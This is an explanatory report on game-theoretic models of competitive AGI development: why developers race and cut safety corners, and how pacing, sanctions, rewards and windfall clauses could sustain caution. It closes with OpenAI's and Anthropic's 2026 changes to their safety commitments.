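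When more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. The industry moves faster, and the AGI it eventually builds is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The cost term in Armstrong's derivation, ε/n, suggests that companies shift spending toward speed because safety spending is most useful to a company if it wins, and each new rival makes winning less likely.

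In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make AGI safer if there are few companies, but they make it more dangerous beyond a critical number of companies. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

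An earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It found that two rivals are the worst case if they value winning much less than they fear disaster, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but beyond an unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone. If nobody crosses it, the developers compete, and stronger products are more likely to win.

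The two results differ because a careless team in Armstrong's model does harm only if it wins, while the least careful developer in Polborn's endangers everyone whether it wins or not. A larger field therefore makes each team in Armstrong's model worry less about its own system. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others faces all of the added risk, however many rivals it has, and the extra strength improves its chance of winning by less when it has more rivals.

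AI companies run their systems side by side, which is closer to Polborn's assumption. But he also assumes that all developers face the same threshold, so five equally careful developers are no more dangerous than one. If each company could fail independently, as in the earlier calculation about a monthly risk ceiling, every additional company would add to the danger. A new entrant can also make things worse in Polborn's own model, where all developers end up with the same restrictions because any developer stricter than the least careful one could loosen its restrictions and become stronger without adding risk. The developer that most wants to win alone determines how loose those restrictions are, so a newcomer that wants to win even more could loosen them for everyone.

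### Racing despite the fear of disaster

Polborn shows that developers may not hold back even if they fear disaster far more than they value winning. In an example of his model with invented numbers, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and two equally strong developers are still at a completely safe level. The competition between them is so close that a 5% advantage in strength would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50% to about 73%.

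Either developer would accept up to 2.1 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk for that advantage. If one takes the advantage, the other can match it without adding any risk, leaving both with the extra risk and the same 50% chance of winning as before. The same calculation would then justify another increase in risk of nearly the same size. If the 5% advantage raised the chance of winning only to 51%, they would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra risk. But if a small advantage is decisive enough, the only equilibrium has no restrictions, however little the developers value the prize.

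Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and a calculation put the risk slightly below it. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model. They used the wrong one for an early hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

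Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more extreme claim: the size of a shared disaster has no effect at all on the decision to deploy first. He considers two players on the verge of deploying AGI. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability a it is safe, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

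- Deploying first: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: SaV − (1 − a)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − a)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. If S is zero, a player prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/a.

Suppose the system is worth 25, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The expected payoff is −10 for deploying first and −20 for letting the rival deploy, so both players would rather go first even though the expected payoff is negative. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the payoffs become −190 and −200, and going first is still better by 10.

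Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, players want to go first once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the second threshold rises to 262.5 while the first stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike.

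The algebra is correct, but the comparison assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If both players held back, neither would face the disaster, and each would get zero instead of −10. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way, with the opponent's acceleration as the default. His result then resembles the bad equilibrium of an assurance game. A large shared danger may still restrain competitors. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can see and respond to each other's decisions to stop, and a high enough risk makes each firm want to stop if the other does.

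Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies may race to build an AGI with a negative expected value, but only when enough companies are competing. Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had left the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The economists think this helps explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. Companies also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up.

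Tan adds that the race speeds up when players consider themselves safer than their rivals. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first seems to lower the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the system had no economic value. Greater fear of disaster makes going first more urgent. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong. By the same formula, a player who thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival win.

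Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they don't change the prize for winning. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which was more restraint than his model allows, but the company still released Astra soon afterwards.

### A near prize and a distant one

The models so far treat the race as a single decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides it into rounds, so that developers can respond to what their rivals have already done. In each round, a developer chooses either SAFE development, which costs a little extra, or UNSAFE development, which is faster by a factor s. Developers earn a small income in each round, and there is a large prize for completing the final step. A developer that chooses UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, with a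 probability that rises to a maximum of p if it chooses UNSAFE in every round.

The researchers simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some developers always choose SAFE and some always choose UNSAFE. Others use a reciprocal strategy, starting with SAFE and then repeating their rival's previous choice.

In one set of simulations, SAFE development takes 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000, or 100 per round, compared with an ordinary income of only 4. The prize is so near that little else matters. If UNSAFE developers work 1.5 times as fast, average earnings per round are roughly as follows, leaving out the small income and costs:

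| | Earnings per round | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are SAFE and share the prize | 50 | 50 |
| Both are UNSAFE and share it sooner | 75(1−p) | 30 |
| An UNSAFE developer beats a SAFE one | 150(1−p) | 60 |
| A SAFE developer loses to an UNSAFE one | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.6, both developers do better if both are SAFE than if both are UNSAFE, but each earns still more by choosing UNSAFE while the other chooses SAFE. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The reciprocal strategy helps little because the race is too short for retaliation to matter much. A developer that falls behind in the first round cannot catch up by copying its rival afterwards.

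With these payoffs, developers do better when all are SAFE than when all are UNSAFE if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But the population settles on safety only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would benefit from a rule that made them all SAFE, and without one they drift towards UNSAFE. From 67% to 78%, the game is an assurance game. A developer facing a SAFE rival does better by being SAFE too, but one that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival still has a higher average payoff from being UNSAFE.

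If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, far less than the ordinary income of 4. Developers then stand to lose far more from a setback than they would gain by finishing early. Safe strategies do much better, and reciprocity protects them because a developer that cuts corners gains an advantage for only one round before its rival responds. When others rarely discover unsafe work, the reciprocal strategy beats constant corner-cutting over a wider range of risks than unconditional safety does. When discovery is likely, unconditional safety does better, presumably because a developer that retaliates by cutting corners also gets caught.

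Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm if the risk is low. When the risk is below 33% in the near-prize case, developers earn more if everyone is UNSAFE, and in some long races the researchers would even encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. The thresholds did not change when they tested setbacks that hit several competitors. A setback that hurt the public, however, would justify caution at lower levels of risk.

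### What people did in an experimental race

One of these researchers later tested a similar game on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other company. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

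The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied companies split the prize. In each round, a Safe choice also paid 1 unit if the rival was Safe and 0.6 if the rival was Unsafe, while an Unsafe choice paid 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of this was the fraction of its choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

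People chose Unsafe almost equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful under the 90% maximum and that attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe.

The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a single Unsafe choice carries a 10% chance of a setback even under the 90% maximum. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, that one choice wins the whole prize, for an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout and tying. Participants could therefore gain a lot from one Unsafe choice, as long as their rivals did not respond.

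The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group differed from each of the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression results imply that people chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was lower, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han's original predictions were unsupported, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. Among participants who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the reciprocal strategy, except that many people began with Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between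 pairs of players, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so those who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out how each person had played in the first round. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations showed no sign that falling behind increased Unsafe choices.

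Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. They also kept the amount of competition constant, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, so the experiment didn't test the shared disaster in the Armstrong and Tan models. It gives some support to the idea that one developer's corner-cutting encourages another's. It provides less evidence on whether a laggard is the first to cut corners. Players in a short online game may also behave quite differently from executives.

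### If the winner does not take most of the prize

The incentive to race is strong only when winning is worth much more than losing. If the follower in the Tan example received 40% of the value instead of nothing, the suicide region would disappear, because players would want to go first only when deployment had a positive expected payoff. With a disaster cost of 1,000, the follower's share would have to be about 49% to have the same effect.

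Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Armstrong's model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it works like a reduction in enmity. If the winner had to give half of its gains to causes that all competitors valued as highly as their own success, enmity would fall by half. This would cut the risk in the earlier table from 67% to 42% for two teams that know each other's capabilities.

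Whether AI will be a winner-takes-most market is uncertain. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes temporary technological leads from those that economic feedback turns into lasting advantages, and warns that governments could overreact to temporary leads or underestimate lasting ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people assume, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

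The experiment offers some support for the idea that one developer's racing provokes others to race, since participants tended to choose Unsafe after another player had. A developer that expects the winner to take everything has the same reason to race whether or not it is right.

### If safety costs little speed

The other common assumption is that precautions slow a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. OpenAI's delays and extra computing costs in 2026 support this. But some research improves both safety and capability, as the AI Futures Project noted.

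If precautions did not slow teams down, every team in Armstrong's model would choose complete safety, because cutting corners would gain it nothing. Halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1, this would lower the risk from 50% to zero if neither knew any team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if each knew both teams' capabilities.

A small speed advantage from cutting corners matters more in the near-prize race of Han and his co-authors than in Armstrong's model, where differences in capability usually outweigh it. If cutting corners makes a developer only 1% faster, their formulas put the range in which developers would benefit from a safety rule but drift away from safety at 1% to 67%. That is wider than the range of 33% to 78% for a developer that is 50% faster, because a 1% advantage adds almost nothing to what the developers earn together but still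 wins the entire prize from a careful rival. Precautions that cause less delay are therefore most useful when a short delay is unlikely to decide who wins.

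## When holding back is in every developer's interest

In the races that Armstrong and Tan describe, each developer decides once and its rivals cannot respond. Real companies watch one another and can slow down or speed up at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse when such companies, if they cared only about profit, would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them. Their starting point is a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to pace frontier AI development. They find that whether companies would slow down depends mainly on how dangerous racing is compared with the extra profit growth it brings.

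### Two firms that can change speed at any time

At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so pausing doesn't undo what the firm has already built. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

The firms face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate stays the same or rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. A firm that pauses above the safety level remains in danger until safety catches up, because its existing system is still too capable for the available precautions.

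A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress by both firms raises both firms' profits. Each firm also discounts future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two policies. Under the racing policy, a firm moves at speed 1 whatever happens. Under the pacing policy, what it does depends on its position:

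- Two firms level with each other and with safety both advance at speed g.
- A firm that is behind its rival races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead slows down and lets its rival catch up, though it may race a little further first.
- Two level firms above the safety level pause until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, waiting costs them too much and they race instead.

The disaster rate can rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the actual, changing rate. Their main theorem gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard. In the table below, a policy is stable if neither firm could gain by abandoning it alone at any point in the game.

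| Effective hazard | Both racing | Both pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Stable | Not stable |
| Between the two cutoffs | Stable | Stable |
| Above (1−g)α | Not stable | Stable |

Each cutoff is an amount of lost profit growth. Profits grow at a rate of α−β when both firms race and g(α−β) when both pace, so racing together adds (1−g)(α−β) to their growth. If the effective hazard is below that difference, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

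If the rival will race regardless, its progress hurts the leader whatever the leader does, so β does not affect the leader's choice. A leader that slows from 1 to g gives up (1−g)α in growth, so it gains only if the danger it avoids is larger.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game and can get stuck in a race that both dislike. The width of this range is (1−g)β, so the range is wider when each firm's progress hurts the other more.

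### A worked case

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The disaster rate rises in proportion to the distance above safety, at a slope that gives an effective hazard of 0.9. Both policies are stable because this hazard lies between the cutoffs.

The model has no natural unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a firm that races adds about 20% a year to its own profit and takes about 10% a year from its rival's. On that scale, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year.

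Two firms that start level with safety would both prefer pacing forever to racing forever, because each gets a payoff of 0.4 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. A payoff of 0.4 means that all of a firm's future profits, after discounting, are worth about four years of its current profit (0.4 time units).

Now suppose that one firm is level with safety and leads its rival by 0.1. If the leader paces at 0.5 while the follower races at 1, the follower draws level after 0.2 time units. During this period, the leader's own progress adds as much to its profit as the follower's progress takes away, so its profit stays flat. After discounting, the period is worth 0.150. What the leader gets afterwards depends on its rival:

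- If both firms then pace, the future is worth 0.4 from that point, or 0.220 after discounting for the wait. The total is 0.370.
- If the rival keeps racing and the leader joins it, the future is worth 0.345 from that point, or 0.189 after discounting. The total is 0.3396.

Racing from the start gives the leader 0.3448. It therefore gains by slowing down if its rival will pace after catching up, and loses slightly if the rival is committed to racing. The same calculation gives these payoffs at other levels of danger:

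| Effective hazard | Race from the start | Slow down, and the rival then paces | Slow down, but the rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

At 0.3, the leader does best by racing. At 1.2, it gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At 0.9, slowing down gains the leader much more if its rival follows than it loses if the rival doesn't, so the leader does better to slow down whenever it puts the chance of the rival following above about 17%. But this lead is small, and the leader would lose more by giving up a larger one.

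The case also shows how much danger profit-seeking firms will put up with. On the ten-year scale, if both race, the chance of a disaster is about a third within five years and 80% within ten. Racing is still stable, because the firms discount the future heavily and a disaster costs them only their own profits.

### Why the threat of renewed racing works

If one firm broke a shared pace and its rival did nothing, the firm would gain a growing lead while the rival stayed safe. But the rival can race too. In the worked example, if the rival responds immediately, the firm that sped up gets a future worth 0.345 instead of 0.4.

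Between the cutoffs, a firm can credibly threaten to race if its rival does, because racing is then its best reply. Threats often fail otherwise because carrying them out would hurt the firm that made them. Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general result for firms whose profits may follow different formulas, as long as the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff. The firms can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values it at least as much as a race at every level of capability they will reach. Both pace until one departs from the agreed path, after which they race forever.

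"Every level" is a demanding condition, because pacing may be worthwhile today but not when the firms are close to a system valuable enough to justify a final sprint. The threat also has to come quickly, because cheating becomes more attractive the longer rivals take to notice a speed-up.

Below the lower cutoff, the threat is useless because both firms prefer the race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing doesn't need the threat.

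Cooperation between firms isn't always as safe as pacing. If the disaster rate is constant and lies between the cutoffs, two firms that are patient enough can each earn more by taking turns developing above the safety level than by pacing. Each accepts the danger from the other's turn because it will get its own. An agreement that suits both firms could therefore expose everyone else to a risk that pacing would avoid.

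### Why faster safety work helps

Faster safety work lets a pacing firm move faster, so racing adds less growth. If safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the worked case fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4.

Racing also becomes less dangerous, because the gap between capability and safety grows more slowly. On its own, this would make racing more attractive. With the same slope as before, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the upper cutoff has fallen further, to 0.4, so racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain in their model.

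But it may not be enough to end racing. If the disaster rate rose less than about 60% as steeply as in the worked case, racing would remain stable even with safety advancing at almost full speed. The firms would never get far enough above the safety level for the danger to outweigh the growth.

Patience also favors holding back, because a race becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts and a patient firm gives more weight to those later dangers. If the discount rate in the worked case were 2 instead of 3, the effective hazard would be about 1.12, and only pacing would be stable.

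### What the model leaves out

The theorem compares only two policies, constant racing and permanent pacing. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is unstable, but patterns that include some racing are still possible. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, but concluding that every equilibrium is a permanent race requires firms to discount the future more heavily than they do in the worked case.

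The model has only two firms. A third could refuse to pace itself, and two careful firms might then have to choose between racing and falling behind. But *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, extends one result to larger groups. In that paper, a firm that stops can't resume. If every firm sees each stop immediately, they all stop by a certain level of technology, however many there are.

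The firms in both papers care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society. A developer that wanted to win for power or prestige would presumably be harder to restrain.

Both firms also know how dangerous the technology is and what the safety level is. Frontier developers know neither, and one that underestimates the danger can start a race, as in the two-firm example.

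*Racing to Ruin* allows for the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops. In one version, the danger is constant and firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Firms in this version race until disaster strikes if they have little confidence that their rival is willing to stop. With moderate confidence, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high confidence, two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever.

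The most important assumption may be that safety progress comes from outside. Frontier developers do much of the safety research themselves. If better safety protected both firms equally, each would have a reason to let the other pay for it, so the rivalry that makes a high g valuable might also keep g low. A government or charity that paid for safety work would then both reduce the danger directly and make restraint more profitable.

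### Five conditions for cooperation

Companies and governments can also change the payoffs. In an earlier and less formal analysis, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make developers more likely to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. The conditions are:

- High trust: each developer is more confident that the others will be careful.
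- Shared upside: being careful together is worth more.
- Low exposure: a careful developer loses less if a rival races.
- Low advantage: a developer that races against a careful rival gains less.
- Shared downside: a race between everyone is worse for each of them.

The two-firm assurance game from the start of this report shows how the conditions work together. Two careful firms earned 60 each, a careful firm facing a racer earned 10, a lone racer earned 50, and two racers earned 24 each. A firm needed to be more than 58% confident in its rival before caution paid. Changing any one of these payoffs by 5 brings the figure below half:

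| Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Shared upside: two careful firms earn 65 | 48% |
| Low exposure: a careful firm facing a racer earns 15 | 47% |
| Low advantage: a lone racer earns 45 | 48% |
| Shared downside: two racers earn 19 | 47% |

Trust isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma version of the example. Someone would have to raise the reward for mutual caution or cut the reward for racing alone, by more than 20 in total.

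Askell and colleagues note that evidence about existing risks can have the same effect as increasing the shared downside by making disasters worse, which nobody would want to do. This is one reason they recommend correcting misconceptions about AI development. They also suggest joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight, and stronger rewards for meeting safety standards.

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators already supply some of these conditions. Customers pay more for safe products, while liability and fines make careless ones less profitable. Askell and colleagues expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A catastrophe could also cost more than a company can pay, and a company that considers only its own losses will ignore any damage beyond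 that.

Trust between rival firms can reinforce itself, and so can distrust, because a firm that sees its rival's confidence fall has reason to lower its own. A believable commitment may start trust growing, but it is difficult to make one convincing. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to more safety and slower work, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

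Voluntary schemes in other industries have had mixed results. Askell and colleagues cite the US nuclear industry's self-regulation body, which inspects plants and shares good practice, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This is probably because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties.

### Rewards and sanctions between rivals

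Without a regulator, developers might reward or punish one another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added both possibilities to their SAFE/UNSAFE race. When the prize was near and UNSAFE developers worked 1.5 times as fast, the problem to solve arose at setback risks between 33% and 78%, where developers would all gain from safety but drifted away from it.

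In the new version, some developers always work safely and sanction any rival that cut corners in the previous round. The sanction slows the rival, but it also slows the developer that imposes it. In practice, a developer might sanction a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

If a sanction slows both firms equally, the paper's formulas give the following results for a race that takes 100 rounds at the safe speed. The right-hand column shows the setback risk above which sanctioning developers tend to displace corner-cutters.

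| Speed lost by each firm | Sanctioning developers win out above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

A loss of 1.5 completely stops both the corner-cutter and the sanctioning firm, so neither ever wins the prize. Even such a wasteful sanction closes the whole gap between 33% and 78%, because cutting corners wins nothing against a developer that will impose it.

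The protection can fade once everyone is SAFE, because sanctioning developers then earn no more than SAFE developers that would never punish anyone. The population can drift towards not punishing, corner-cutters can then return, and the cycle starts again. A voluntary norm may therefore be weakest after a long period without violations, when companies have let their means of enforcing it lapse.

Sanctions can also over-regulate. If a sanction slows its user by 0.1 and its target by 0.8, the SAFE firm moves at 0.9 and the corner-cutter at 0.7, so the SAFE firm wins the race at any level of risk. When the risk is below 33%, this leaves developers slower and poorer than if everyone had cut corners.

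Rewards don't have this drawback in the model. A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to make a SAFE rival faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the rival gains 0.5 more than the rewarding developer loses, rewarding developers can displace corner-cutters when the risk is above 67%. If the difference is 1.5, the threshold falls to 44%. At low risks, rewards leave the faster UNSAFE development in place.

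Few developers end up giving rewards, because a SAFE developer that accepts them and gives none always does better. Rewards still help safety spread, because the SAFE developers who receive them become more common. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, sanctions usually reduce corner-cutting at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that costs a lot but has an even larger effect.

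Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when people can establish early that the risk is high. As in their earlier paper, they count only what developers earn, so sanctions at low risk might still be worth having if a setback would hurt the public.

Rewarding developers with speed also looks questionable under the Fudenberg–Koh model. In Han's race, a SAFE developer creates no danger however fast it moves. But if danger comes from capability advancing faster than safety work, helping a careful developer go faster could push its capability past the safety level. Money or government contracts might be a better reward, provided the developer didn't use them to race faster.

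### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors in 2020, would reduce the prize for winning an AI race. Developers would promise in advance to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues showed that such a promise makes the Armstrong race safer, but it also lowers developers' potential profits, so they might refuse to sign.

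The answer depends on how much they value the causes. Take two teams that regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, have a maximum capability of 1, and know each other's capabilities once the race begins. If they must decide on the clause before knowing who is ahead, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Value of donations, compared with keeping the money | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
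|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | Equal | 42% | 0.44 |
| Half | Half as much | 52% | 0.24 |
| Half | Nothing | 67% | 0.08 |
| All | Half as much | 0% | 0.50 |

If a team gets no satisfaction from the donations, it loses by signing, and the clause does nothing for safety. Otherwise, even a promise to give everything away can leave the teams better off, because they then have no reason to take risks to win. In this example, a team does better under the full pledge than with no clause if it values a donated dollar more than a sixth as much as a dollar it keeps. With five teams, the race without a clause is so dangerous that valuing a donated dollar a thirtieth as much is enough. Bova and colleagues likewise find that developers have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous.

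A team that discovers it is far ahead may reconsider its pledge. Suppose its lead is 0.8 and it values donations half as much as its own profit. Without a clause, it would choose a safety level of 0.8 and expect a payoff of 0.8. A full pledge would reduce its payoff to 0.5, but a pledge of one third would make the race completely safe and raise its payoff to about 0.83. Bova and colleagues find that developers rarely want to withdraw even after learning one another's capabilities, but the size of the pledge matters to a strong leader.

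Developers could agree that the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so that none benefits from the others' promises without making its own. But this would also let any single developer block the clause. Collecting the money is a harder problem, because the winner would owe it just after gaining an enormous advantage and might by then be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

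## What happens when one developer slows down alone

Sanctions and windfall clauses need several developers to take part, but a developer can also hold back alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field needs coordination between companies and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to hold back alone. In 2026, both retreated from those promises, and both also paused some of their work.

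### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

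A promise like this could make Armstrong's race much safer. In that model, when capabilities are public, a close runner-up limits how careful the leader can be, and a runner-up that withdraws and helps the leader removes that limit. But the runner-up must first conclude that its rival is both trustworthy and likely to win, and it would lose most of its business by acting on that conclusion. OpenAI has another reason to avoid that conclusion, because its Charter also states that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society.

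OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that no longer include the Charter's promise to help another project finish first, according to Euronews (2026). That month, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring, which fits poorly with that promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and still contained the promise, so it is unclear which document prevails.

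The clause may no longer matter, because no rival can reach AGI first if OpenAI already has. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, seemed stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has an exit clause in case competitors are careless. Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up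 with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic introduced the relevant safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

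Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as the danger became clearer, but policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. The company introduced its third level of safeguards alone in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but the higher levels might be impossible without help. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

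These difficulties explain why Anthropic might be unable to meet its own requirements, which is the situation the pledge was for. The case for developing more powerful models anyway also depends on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would make things worse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

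The argument resembles Tan's case of a player that goes first because it considers its own system safer. The reasoning could be correct for Anthropic, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI notes that RAND's Security Level 4, a demanding security standard, is now among the industry recommendations, but that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. It will report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

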